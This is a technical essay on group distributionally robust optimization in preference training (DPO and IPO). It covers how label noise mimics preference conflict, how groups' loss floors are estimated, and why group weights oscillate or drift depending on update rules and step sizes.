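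The minimum worst-group excess is positive even when two groups agree, if one group's labels are noisier. Log loss is lowest when a model matches the recorded label frequencies, and matching the noisy group's frequencies requires a less confident model than matching the clean group's. A positive value therefore does not prove that the groups prefer different responses. A threshold cannot reliably separate noise from conflict either, because two clean groups that split 70 to 30 in opposite directions have a minimum worst-group excess of 0.08, the same as two groups in full agreement when one of them has 20% wrong labels.

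A different loss can remove the remainder. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on losses for which ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is constant, and prove that the resulting reward ranks responses correctly despite noisy labels. With these losses, random flips only shrink the loss curve and shift it upward, so the best margin stays the same. One simple example is the probability the model gives to the losing response. On the single pair, this loss gives a minimum worst-group excess of zero when the groups agree and 0.375 when they oppose each other.

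The raw group DRO weights are the same as before. They still collapse onto the noisy group when both groups prefer A, but this is now harmless because training on that group also moves the model toward full confidence in A.

If the flip rate ε is known, one can also correct the DPO loss itself. Replacing ℓ(s) with ((1 − ε)ℓ(s) − εℓ(−s))/(1 − 2ε) makes the noisy group's expected loss equal to its loss on clean labels. *PLC-DPO* lists this kind of correction among existing methods.

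A symmetric loss and the correction with ε = 0.2 both treat the 20% of labels that disagree with the majority as mistakes. If the group truly splits 80 to 20, both push the model to ignore the minority's preferences. Distinguishing noise from real disagreement requires information about the annotators that the labels don't contain.

### Estimating the floors

The floors in these examples come from known label frequencies. In a real run, someone has to estimate them, usually by training a separate model for each group. DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of pretraining data, instead subtracts the loss of a single reference model, and RHO-LOSS does something similar for individual examples.

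Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm is slow because it refits the whole model each time the weights change. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster scheme that trains one model per group alongside the shared model. Each round, it draws an example from every group, computes the loss of the shared model and of that group's own model on the example, and uses the difference to update the group's weight. Early on, the groups' own models are poor, so their losses overstate the floors and the excess losses come out too small. Zhang, Bai and colleagues proved that for convex losses this bias fades quickly enough for the error after t rounds to shrink roughly as 1/√t. Until the bias fades, the weights partly reflect how quickly each group's own model learns.

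Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, estimate all the floors first and then solve the problem with the estimates fixed. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the computation, whereas it quadrupled the computation for earlier methods. Their analysis also assumes convexity. The floors are each group's lowest loss on the training set, which may be close to zero for every group in a large neural network. If the floors are zero, subtracting them gives ordinary group DRO.

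The most obvious difficulty in preference training is that some groups are small. A model trained on a few dozen comparisons will do badly on new ones, so its held-out loss overstates the floor, while its training loss understates the floor if the model has memorized the labels.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, studied this problem in medicine, grouping patients by the combination of tests they had. For log loss, a group's floor is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the test results are known. Two groups from the same population can therefore have different floors just because doctors ordered more tests for one of them.

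In an artificial dataset built so that the true floors are known, all patients come from the same distribution, with three possible outcomes, and the groups differ only in which tests they record. The largest group has 4,000 patients, very noisy tests and a floor of 1.01, just below the loss of 1.10 from blind guessing. The smallest has 100 patients, clean tests and a floor of 0.15. Group DRO left the smallest group's loss 0.51 above its floor, while the largest group's loss was within 0.02 of its floor. Training on excess loss, the amount above the floor, reduced the worst excess to 0.39, averaged over six seeds. When no two groups shared a test, the worst excess fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

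This dataset contains nothing like a conflict of preferences, because the same outcomes produce the same kinds of results in every group. The largest group had a loss that training could not reduce. In a variant with a group of only 30 patients, the two objectives performed about equally well (0.67 and 0.65) because the neglected group also had the highest loss.

A model trained on one group alone can give a poor estimate of that group's floor. In the same variant, such models had a worst excess of 0.83, so using their test losses as the floors would have overstated one floor by that much. Konti and colleagues try to avoid such errors with nested cross-validation. For each group, they use one part of the data to choose among 14 candidate models, including some trained on all groups, and test the chosen one on patients not used in the choice. They then lower the estimate by a margin that is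 larger for small groups, because an estimate that is too high would hide a group's excess.

That precaution made the results worse on heart-disease records from four hospitals. The Swiss hospital had 123 patients, and the margin lowered its estimated floor from 0.24 to 0.08. In otherwise identical models, training on excess loss gave a worst excess of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for group DRO, even though the score used the same estimated floors as the training. On a national health survey, where the groups' estimated floors were all between 0.24 and 0.28, the two objectives gave similar results.

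The effect of errors in the estimated floors depends on how unequal those errors are. Konti and colleagues proved that if every floor is wrong by the same amount, the best model doesn't change, and that otherwise the loss in worst-group excess is at most the difference between the largest and smallest error. On the single pair with both groups preferring A, a moderate error is enough to bring back the original problem. Estimating the noisy group's floor as 0.30 instead of 0.50, with the clean group's floor correct, raises the noisy group's weight from 0.38 to 0.91 and the clean group's excess from 0.08 to 0.20, and an error of 0.23 restores the full collapse.

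There are also cases where subtracting even the correct floors seems like a mistake. Agarwal and Zhang give one themselves, with three candidate models and two distributions. With their small constant set to 0.01, the losses are:

| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
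| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the largest regret selects f₂, whose loss is 0.01 lower than f₃'s on distribution 1 but 0.5 higher on distribution 2. Minimizing the largest loss selects f₃, which they call arguably the right choice. The two criteria disagree because f₁ sets the floor, or lowest achievable loss, on distribution 1 at zero, and no acceptable compromise can approach that. They suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models differ greatly between distributions, possibly through overfitting. In preference data, the same problem could arise if a group's own model memorized its labels, which would make the group's estimated floor far too low.

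One can also limit a noisy group's influence without estimating any floors. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the worst group with the average of the k worst, which caps every weight at 1/k, or one half when k = 2. The cap protects the other groups from a single outlier, but it also prevents the weights from collapsing onto one group, so a weight stuck at 0.5 could come from a noisy group or a dissatisfied one.

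*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary worst-group loss and allows arbitrary label corruption. For a single artificial neuron, it gives an efficient algorithm whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee is about the model's loss, which still includes each group's noise, so it gives no reason to expect the weights to avoid the noisiest group.

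### When every example has its own weight

Group DRO has only one weight per group, so it cannot single out individual wrong labels. Errors spread evenly over all groups raise every group's loss floor by a similar amount and may hardly move the weights. The effect is large when the errors are concentrated in one group. In the demonstration from *Focus on the Common Good*, group DRO ended up training only on the group with 20% wrong labels.

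Other robust methods use no group labels and weight each example according to its loss. Wrong labels directly harm these methods. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) tested several of them on film-review sentences, replacing each training label with a random one at rates from 0 to 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, the average test accuracy of methods that set weights directly from the losses fell from about 85% to about 65%. If the random labels were drawn evenly from the two classes, only about 5% of the labels were wrong at that rate.

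Michel and colleagues' own method, which trains a second network, the adversary, to choose the weights, lost about 5 points at the same rate. They think scattered errors are harder for a network to pick out than systematic failures. A large enough adversary could still learn to pick them out, but they suspected that training at the same pace as the classifier prevents this. In a toy problem with two domains, one very rare, they gave the adversary extra steps between the classifier's updates. Accuracy on the worse domain fell, and larger adversaries made it fall further. In the film-review experiment, every method had dropped to chance by a replacement rate of 0.5.

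*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the adversary more explicitly, by allowing only weights that depend on simple features of the data. The paper compares this method with CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and JTT, which trains once and then trains again with more weight on the examples the model got wrong. With random label noise added to Waterbirds and to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the constrained method had clearly better worst-group accuracy than either. On artificial data, JTT put most of its extra weight on mislabeled points and the final model memorized them, while the constrained adversary gave weight only to the true minority.

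The protection depends on errors having no simple pattern. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that an adversary that can separate the mislabeled points will put its weight on them. In preference data, group membership is about as simple as a feature can be. If one team of annotators misunderstood the instructions, a group weight can rise on that team's comparisons as easily as on those of a neglected minority.

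Evenly spread label errors hurt group DRO badly on Waterbirds, where its accuracy dropped under 30% label noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that AFR, another method guided by losses, fell from 88.3% to 52.9% in the same experiment. These drops may not contradict the argument that evenly spread noise leaves group weights alone, because groups in Waterbirds depend on the label. If the noisy labels also determine the groups, land birds mislabeled as waterbirds will far outnumber the 56 real images of waterbirds on land. When preference data is grouped by annotators' country, a wrong label does not change the annotator's group, so the Waterbirds results may overstate the danger for preference data.

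Some evidence suggests that noisy labels may not produce the same weights as conflict. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a method that gives more weight to high-loss images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method still outperformed random reweighting and ordinary training when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The proposed explanation is that a mislabeled image's loss varies erratically during training, so the image rarely stays among the highest-loss examples, whereas images from an underrepresented group stay there consistently.

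That explanation may well be right for single images, but it doesn't help much with groups. Averaging over a group smooths out the erratic losses, leaving a steady excess caused by the share of wrong labels. A noisy group would then look as consistent as an underrepresented one.

*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reduces the weight of high-loss examples, on the grounds that they are more likely to be mislabeled. Applied to preferences, this rule would protect the majority from careless annotators, but it would also give less weight to people with unusual tastes. Group DRO does the opposite, so it would give more weight to both. Choosing between the two rules requires an assumption about why the loss is high, and neither method includes a test of that assumption.

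A small set of trustworthy labels provides evidence independent of the noisy labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training examples by how much they help on a carefully labeled set with known groups. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong, and most correctly labeled minority examples received more weight than the rest. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the trusted set. Building such a set for preferences would mean rechecking some comparisons from every group, for instance by asking the same annotators again. The recheck has to preserve sincere minority answers as carefully as it removes mistakes.

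## Why do group weights oscillate?

Group weights can oscillate because the weights and the model respond to each other with a delay. When one group has the higher loss, its weight rises and the next model updates favour that group. If these updates raise the other group's loss, the gap between the losses closes and then reverses. The first group's weight is still high at that point because it reflects all the earlier gaps, so the model overshoots. That weight then falls, the model moves back, and the process repeats with the groups swapped.

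### The loop in the two-group example

The quadratic example has losses L₁ = (x − a)² and L₂ = (x + a)² + c, so the groups' preferences are 2a apart and c is the second group's loss floor. Write u for log(q₂/q₁). When the steps are small, the two updates behave like a pair of differential equations:

dx/dt = −2η_θ(x − a(q₁ − q₂)) and du/dt = η_q(4ax + c).

Under the first equation, the model moves toward the best compromise for the current weights. The second adds up the loss gap, L₂ − L₁ = 4ax + c.

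Close to the solution these equations become linear. Let X and U be the distances of x and u from their settled values, and let s be the product of the two settled weights. A small U lowers q₁ by sU and raises q₂ by the same amount, which gives

dX/dt = −2η_θX − 4aη_θsU and dU/dt = 4aη_qX.

Solutions proportional to e^(λt) must satisfy λ² + 2η_θλ + 16a²sη_θη_q = 0, so

λ = −η_θ ± √(η_θ² − 16a²sη_θη_q).

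The weights oscillate when the expression under the root is negative, which happens when the weight step size divided by the model step size exceeds 1/(16a²s). This threshold is 1/4 for a = 1 and c = 0. The real part of λ is then −η_θ, so in continuous time the oscillations always die out. With these values of a and c and both step sizes at 0.1, the period is about 36 steps, and less than 3% of the amplitude is left after one period.

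Real training takes discrete steps. If the weights and the model each update using the other's old values, each step multiplies the squared size of a swing by 1 − 2η_θ + 16a²sη_θη_q. The swings grow once the weight step size exceeds 1/(8a²s), or 1/2 in the same example. This threshold doesn't depend on the model step size, which affects only how fast the swings grow or shrink.

| a | c | Settled weights | Swings appear when η_q/η_θ exceeds | Simultaneous swings grow when η_q exceeds |
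|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 25 | 50 |

Growing swings eventually level off because the weights respond less to u as they approach 0 or 1. With a = 1, c = 0, a weight step size of 1 and a model step size of 0.1, the weights settle into a steady cycle, each moving between about 0.01 and 0.99 roughly every 14 steps.

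### The order of the updates

Sagawa et al. and Ramesh et al. update the weights first and use the new weights in the model step. This order removes the threshold of 1/2. Near the solution, each step multiplies the squared size of a swing by 1 − 2η_θ, whatever the weight step size η_q. The weights become unstable only when η_q exceeds (1 − η_θ)/(4a²sη_θ), which is 9 for a = 1, c = 0 and η_θ = 0.1. With this order, the settings that gave a permanent cycle between 0.01 and 0.99 give swings that fade within a few dozen steps.

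Here is a run in that order, with a = 1, c = 0 and both step sizes at 0.1. It starts with equal weights and the model at the first group's favourite, x = 1.

| Step | x | Second group's weight | Loss gap L₂ − L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 6 | −0.07 | 0.76 | −0.3 |
| 11 | −0.31 | 0.68 | −1.2 |
| 18 | −0.14 | 0.50 | −0.6 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.0 |

The second group's weight rises to 0.76, falls back past one half and dips to 0.46. After that the movement is hard to see.

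Momentum can make the swings grow again, even in the published order. Sagawa and colleagues use momentum for the model in practice, so each model step repeats part of the earlier steps and responds to old weights. With a momentum coefficient μ and a small model step size, swings grow when the weight step size exceeds (1 − μ)/(8a²sμ). For the common value μ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.056 in the same example.

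At the other extreme, the model can respond immediately to a change in the weights. For IPO with a log-linear policy (where only the last layer of the model is trained), Ramesh and colleagues replace the gradient step with a weighted regression that can be solved exactly. In the quadratic example with full-information weight updates, solving exactly at every step multiplies the distance U by 1 − 8a²sη_q. The weights then approach their settled values without oscillating as long as the weight step size η_q is below 1/(8a²s).

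### What can be inferred from a swing

This loop can cause oscillation only if moving the model toward one group makes the other worse off. If a = 0, the loss gap is always c, and the weights move in one direction until one group has all the weight.

Group weights can oscillate even when the groups have the same preferences. The two groups whose label errors fell on different pairs of responses agreed completely, but reducing one group's loss can still increase the other's, so their weights can oscillate.

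The absence of swings is even weaker evidence about conflict. A run shows no swings if it starts at the solution, however far apart the groups are, or if its weight step size is small relative to its model step size. When the second group's floor is so high that the group takes all the weight, s is zero and the loop is broken, even though the first group may be served very badly.

The size of the trade-off is the one thing that swings can reveal and settled weights can't. Two rows in the table of thresholds have the same settled weights, 0.25 and 0.75, but in the row where a is twice as large, swings appear at a quarter of the step-size ratio. DPO behaves similarly. Suppose there is a single contested pair, and the model's only parameter is its score margin between the two responses. Groups split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90 have the same settled weights as groups split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55, but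 the strongly opposed groups start to swing when the ratio of step sizes exceeds about 0.1, and the weakly opposed ones only above 6.25. In principle, one could calculate the size of the trade-off from the period of the swings and the step sizes.

That calculation is unlikely to work outside a toy model. With the IPO loss, a equals (2p − 1)/(2β) for a group in which a share p prefers the first response, so halving β doubles a and cuts the threshold to a quarter, even if the people and labels stay the same. Ramesh and colleagues also trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts each parameter's step size, so their runs have no single model step size to put into the formula. Periods are probably comparable only between runs with identical settings.

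### Games with nothing to damp the swings

Group DRO is a two-player zero-sum game in which one player picks the model to lower the weighted loss and the other picks the group weights to raise it. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) build their algorithms on this view in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, and in a convex problem this equilibrium solves group DRO. The second player updates the weights with multiplicative weights, an old rule from game theory.

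Most of the theory concerns bilinear games, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. In a simple preference version, the model can only mix two fixed policies, using the first with probability p, and the two groups' losses are 1 − p and p. Both players use multiplicative weights. At equilibrium, p = 1/2 and the groups have equal weight. Linearizing as before gives no counterpart to the term −2η_θX, so nothing pulls the model back toward equilibrium.

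In continuous time, play then circles the equilibrium. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) proves that the players' summed Kullback-Leibler divergence from an equilibrium that uses every option stays constant. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) extends the result to a broad family of learning rules, under which almost every trajectory keeps returning close to where it has been and so never converges.

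Discrete steps turn the circle into an outward spiral. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) showed that play moves away from such an equilibrium. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proved that, for every constant step size, play moves toward the boundary, where some option has almost no weight. Near the equilibrium in the mixing example, a step size of 0.1 gives cycles of about 126 steps, each 17% larger than the last. With a step size of 0.01, each cycle takes ten times as many steps and is 1.6% larger than the last. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues, 2021) shows that plain multiplicative weights fails to converge on a random game with ten options per player, and notes that a smaller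 step size would not help.

The players' average choices still converge to equilibrium, even though their actual choices may cycle or behave chaotically. A player's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that the total amount players could gain by switching from their average choices is exactly their summed regret divided by the number of rounds, T. This potential gain measures how far the averages are from equilibrium. It shrinks toward zero under multiplicative weights with a suitable step size, because regret then grows only like √T.

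The quadratic example shows why averaging works. Because u is a running total of the loss gaps, it can stay bounded only if the average gap shrinks toward zero, which puts the average x at the solution, −c/(4a). The average weights must then equal the settled weights. In the run above, the second group's weight averages 0.525 over the first 100 steps, compared with a settled value of 0.5.

Averaging matters when choosing which model to deploy. Soma and colleagues' algorithm returns the average of the models produced during training. Ramesh and colleagues also prove convergence only for the average, and only for convex losses, but their algorithm returns the last model. If the weights are still oscillating when training stops, that model favours one of the groups partly because of when training stopped.

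A strongly convex loss for the model can damp the oscillation. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, and in the quadratic example this curvature supplies the damping term. With a small enough weight step size, the last model then converges along with the average, which no constant step size achieves in the bilinear game. Cai, Luo and colleagues describe a related remedy, adding a regularization term to both players' objectives. Standard gradient methods then converge in the last iterate, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step, but to the equilibrium of the modified game.

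Preference training probably lies between these two cases. The IPO loss is quadratic in the margin, while the DPO loss flattens as the margin grows, so it damps less on pairs where the model is already confident. A large network also has many directions in which the loss hardly curves.

### Optimistic updates and long plateaus

Optimistic multiplicative weights is the standard fix for cycling. In place of the latest payoff, its update uses twice the latest payoff minus the previous one, which is a crude forecast of the next payoff. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves that the last iterate converges for smooth convex-concave problems when both players choose probability vectors and the constant step size is small enough. Earlier global proofs needed a bilinear game or other special conditions. The theorem does not cover preference training,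 because a language model's parameters are not a probability vector and its loss is not convex.

Even where convergence holds, it can take arbitrarily long. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) constructs a game with two options per player in which one option has an equilibrium probability of about δ. After 1/δ rounds the players are still a fixed distance from equilibrium, however small δ is, because past payoffs continue to affect their choices. In an early phase, one option does better round after round, and its accumulated lead pushes its probability extremely close to 1 (within e⁻⁵⁰ at one point, so the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision). When the payoffs reverse, the lead takes a long time to shrink. Meanwhile, the other player keeps moving and overshoots the equilibrium, so the distance from equilibrium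 rises and falls in a seesaw pattern.

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the delay geometrically. Near the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero, large changes in the accumulated payoffs barely change the probabilities, so each step makes almost no progress. The paper compares two small games over 1,500 steps and finds much slower convergence when the equilibrium probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 than when they are equal. This suggests that group weights take longer to settle when their final values are lopsided than when they are balanced.

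Ordinary group DRO has the same memory. If the second group's loss is higher by 0.1 for 1,000 updates, with a weight step size of 0.5, the log ratio of the weights reaches 50. If the gap then reverses, the weights take another 1,000 updates to become equal again. A plot would show the second group's weight at 1 for most of that time, then falling from 0.95 to 0.05 in about 120 updates. Orabona makes the related point that optimistic updates may slow down because they are near the boundary, even when the solution is elsewhere. A flat stretch at 0 or 1 is therefore poor evidence that a run has converged.

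This pattern has occurred in speech recognition. *CTC-DRO* (2025) trained a model on several languages, treating each as a group and balancing the amount of data across them. Under group DRO, the weights swung close to 0 and 1 at various stages, and a single language had almost all the weight for extended periods. Speakers of different languages do not disagree about how to transcribe the same recording, so the swings cannot come from preference conflict. They could come from competition for the model's capacity, differences in the languages' losses, or the update rule itself. The paper's method changes the objective for the weights. On the same data, this change spread the weights more evenly and made them fluctuate much less.

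Some algorithms forget faster, such as the method of Fasoulakis and colleagues. It first takes a very large trial step, which amounts to finding each player's best response, and then updates the weights against that response. The method converged with damped oscillations, about ten times faster on average than optimistic weights in small games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that it also avoids the slow phase in the game built by Cai, Kroer and colleagues, though it adds some regret.

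### Jumps from sampling

Drawing one group at a time can also make the weights oscillate, even when the groups have identical preferences and there is no trade-off between them. In the algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues, a group with 2% of the data is drawn about once in 50 steps, and its loss is multiplied by 50 when it is. With a loss of 0.69 and a weight step size of 0.01, each draw multiplies the group's weight by exp(0.01 × 50 × 0.69), or about 1.41, before renormalization. A weight of 0.50 rises to 0.585, then falls back over the next 49 or so steps as the other groups receive smaller, more frequent increases, producing a sawtooth pattern.

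Because the draws are random, the small group sometimes comes up twice in quick succession and sometimes not at all for 150 steps, so the jumps also add up to slower movements. Suppose there are two groups, one with 2% of the data, and both losses stay at 0.69. After 1,000 steps, the log ratio of the weights has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a weight that started at 0.50 could easily be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. Under Sagawa and colleagues' uniform sampling with the same step size, the corresponding range is 0.45 to 0.55.

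Disagreement between the groups limits how far their weights drift. When there is a trade-off, a weight that drifts too high changes the model, and the resulting change in losses pushes the weight back. When the groups want the same thing, their losses stay equal whatever the weights are, so nothing corrects the drift. Slow, irregular swings in the weights can therefore be a sign of agreement.

Soma and colleagues draw groups in proportion to their current weights and divide the loss by the weight, which keeps the loss estimate correct on average. When a group whose weight has fallen to 0.02 is drawn, its weight is multiplied by 1.41. At a weight of 0.001, the factor is almost 1,000, and a single draw raises the weight to about one half. They report that decreasing step sizes stabilize their algorithm in practice and often work better than fixed ones.

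In theory, sampling noise alone can bring group weights close to collapse over long runs. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who draw one option at random each round and update on the resulting payoffs. The random version moves away from the equilibrium even if it starts there, whereas the deterministic version stays. In two-player games, the players end up spending almost all their time with nearly all their probability on one option. For group weights, that would mean nearly all the weight is on one group at almost any moment, although the averages over time stay balanced. These results assume a fixed step size and a bilinear game, so the damping in a strongly convex problem may prevent this outcome.

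### What to plot

Group weights are easier to interpret as log ratios than as raw values between 0 and 1. On a log-ratio scale, a group's weight jumps by about the same amount each time the group is sampled with about the same loss, and a plateau at 1 becomes a visible slope. Marking the steps at which each small group was sampled shows how much of the movement is a sawtooth pattern caused by sampling.

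The same plot should also show averaged weights. Averaging over one or more full periods removes a regular oscillation and estimates the settled weights, though the limits on interpreting those weights still apply. An average from the first step onward still includes the early transient, whose contribution after T steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. If the average keeps drifting, the weights may be wandering at random or still moving toward the boundary.

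The most useful addition is each group's loss, measured on a fixed set of its comparisons so that the order of the draws doesn't affect it. With two groups, a weight peaks when the loss gap crosses zero, because every update until then has raised it. In the run in the table, the second group's weight peaks at step 6, just as the gap changes sign. The gap is lowest at step 11 and the weight is lowest at step 24, a lag of about a third of a period. With weaker damping, the lag would be closer to a quarter.

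The lag alone does not show that the feedback loop causes the oscillation, because the update rule would produce it even if the losses rose and fell for an unrelated reason. Evidence for the loop has to come from how the model responds to the weights. After a group's weight rises above its average, that group's loss should fall and the other's should rise. If both losses rise and fall together, the cause is more likely something that affects the whole model, such as a change in the learning rate. Regular oscillation caused by the loop should also speed up when the weight step size increases, so varying the step size is a natural test.

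Group weights may also swing when training runs in rounds, with new preference data collected from the latest model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that repeated IPO can make the policy oscillate when preferences are cyclic (A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the updates are aggressive, and most of the comparisons come from the current model. Their analysis of DPO found similar behaviour. Neither method uses group weights, but if a team learned them during such training, the weights could follow the policy's oscillation, so the plot should also mark where each round of data collection begins.

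## How much of a trajectory comes from the training set-up?

Much of a trajectory can come from the training set-up. Two groups whose losses always differ by the same small amount can end with nearly equal weights or with weights in a ratio of 148 to 1, depending on how the update rule treats past losses. The weight step size can make the weights oscillate, and several less obvious settings also affect where they end up.

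### Running totals and current losses

Suppose one group's loss stays 0.05 above another's, and the weight step size is 0.01. Under group DRO, each update adds 0.0005 to the logarithm of the weight ratio. After 10,000 updates the logarithm is 5, so the ratio is e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and the first group has 99% of the weight.

Another rule ignores the past and computes the weights afresh from the current losses:

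q_g = exp(ηL_g) / (exp(ηL₁) + … + exp(ηL_m)).

This is a softmax with sharpness η. If η is 1, a gap of 0.05 gives the first group odds of 1.05 to 1, or 51% of the weight, at both step 1 and step 10,000.

The two rules are closely related because, from a uniform start, group DRO's weights after T updates equal a softmax of the groups' average losses so far, with a sharpness of η_qT. In the example, the sharpness is 1 after 100 updates and 100 after 10,000. A small persistent gap between the groups' losses therefore produces more lopsided weights in a longer run, even if the losses never change.

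Dividing the log ratio of two weights by η_qT removes this effect. The result is the average loss gap over the run, here 5/100 = 0.05, which can be compared across runs of different lengths and step sizes. The calculation fails if the algorithm caps the weights or mixes them with a uniform distribution.

The softmax rule solves a softened version of the worst-group problem. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard proof that the rule's weights maximize the weighted loss plus H(q)/η, a bonus for spreading the weight, where H is the entropy −Σ q_g log q_g and η is the sharpness. With m groups, the maximum lies between the worst group's loss and that loss plus (log m)/η. For two groups and a sharpness of 1, (log m)/η is 0.69, as large as the entire DPO loss at the start of training. At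 this sharpness the rule stays close to ordinary averaging over groups, so nearly equal weights don't show that it serves the groups equally well. At a sharpness of 100, (log m)/η is 0.007, and the gap of 0.05 in loss again gives odds of 148 to 1.

A moving-average rule falls between these two. Every update replaces each group's score S_g with (1 − β)S_g + βL_g, and the weights are a softmax of the scores. Panaganti and colleagues set β to 0.12, so the influence of a past loss halves every five or six updates. If a long-standing gap suddenly reverses, the scores change places after six updates, whereas Group DRO would need as many updates as the original gap had lasted. A plot of Group DRO's weights therefore mostly shows the history of the run, while a plot of the moving-average weights shows the last few dozen steps, including their noise.

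### Equal losses at the start

Every group's DPO loss starts at log 2, even if the reference model already ranks one group's favourite responses first and another group's last. The first gaps between the groups' losses therefore reflect how quickly the model learns from each group's comparisons. The reference model's initial ranking affects these gaps only by changing that speed.

Response length can also slow learning, as wrong labels do. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If training shifts every token's log-probability by the same amount, a pair of responses twice as long gains twice the margin. A group that compares short responses could then gain weight early only because its margins grow more slowly.

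With a cumulative rule, an early difference in learning speed can permanently change the group weights. Suppose two groups have fully compatible preferences and both losses fall from log 2 towards zero, one halving every 350 steps and the other every 700. The gap between the losses adds up to about 350 over the whole run. At a weight step size of 0.01, the log ratio of the weights ends at 3.5 and the slower group has 97% of the weight, although the model by then serves both groups perfectly. Under a softmax over the current losses with a sharpness of 1, the slower group's weight would peak at 54% around step 700 and then return to 50%. The example assumes fixed learning speeds. In a real run, the extra weight would speed up the slower group's learning, which should reduce the final imbalance.

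IPO losses also start equal, but at 1/(4β²), where β is now the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. For β = 0.1, the starting loss is 25. If the algorithm samples one group at a time with a weight step size of 0.01, one draw multiplies that group's weight by 1.28 before renormalization, compared with 1.007 for DPO. Switching from DPO to IPO without changing the step size would therefore produce a much rougher curve from the same people.

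Adding another term to the loss can remove the common start. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a method for training AI agents on experts' decisions, starts with the policy equal to the reference but adds a multiple of −log π(a⁺|s), where a⁺ is the expert's action in situation s. This term is large when the expert's action has a low probability under the model. If group weights followed such a combined loss, they would favour groups whose preferred responses are improbable under the model from the first update.

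### Losses near zero

Once every training loss is near zero, group DRO's weights barely move. With losses of 0.001 and 0.002 and a step size of 0.01, another 10,000 updates change the ratio of the two groups' weights by only about 10%, so the slow learner above would keep roughly 97% of the weight. Weights computed as a softmax of current losses would instead drift back to equal.

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that vanishing training losses undermined group DRO. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is nearly optimal for both average and worst-group training loss, whatever the group weights. Group DRO then has little left to correct, even though the model can still fail on new examples from a rare group.

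They compared three ways of training on Waterbirds, CelebA (recognizing hair colour) and MultiNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The table gives the percent accuracy on new examples from the worst group, first for ordinary training on the average loss and then for group DRO.

| Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
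| Standard | 60.0, 76.9 | 41.1, 41.1 | 65.7, 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3, 84.6 | 37.8, 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7, 86.0 | 25.0, 88.3 | 66.0, 77.7 |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the standard one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping cut training from 300 passes through the data to one for Waterbirds, from 50 to one for CelebA, and from 20 to three for MultiNLI. Both changes stopped the networks from fitting every example, and the choice of weights then made a large difference. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement under standard regularization, but they report a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. The weights can still affect a model before its losses vanish, which may explain the exception.

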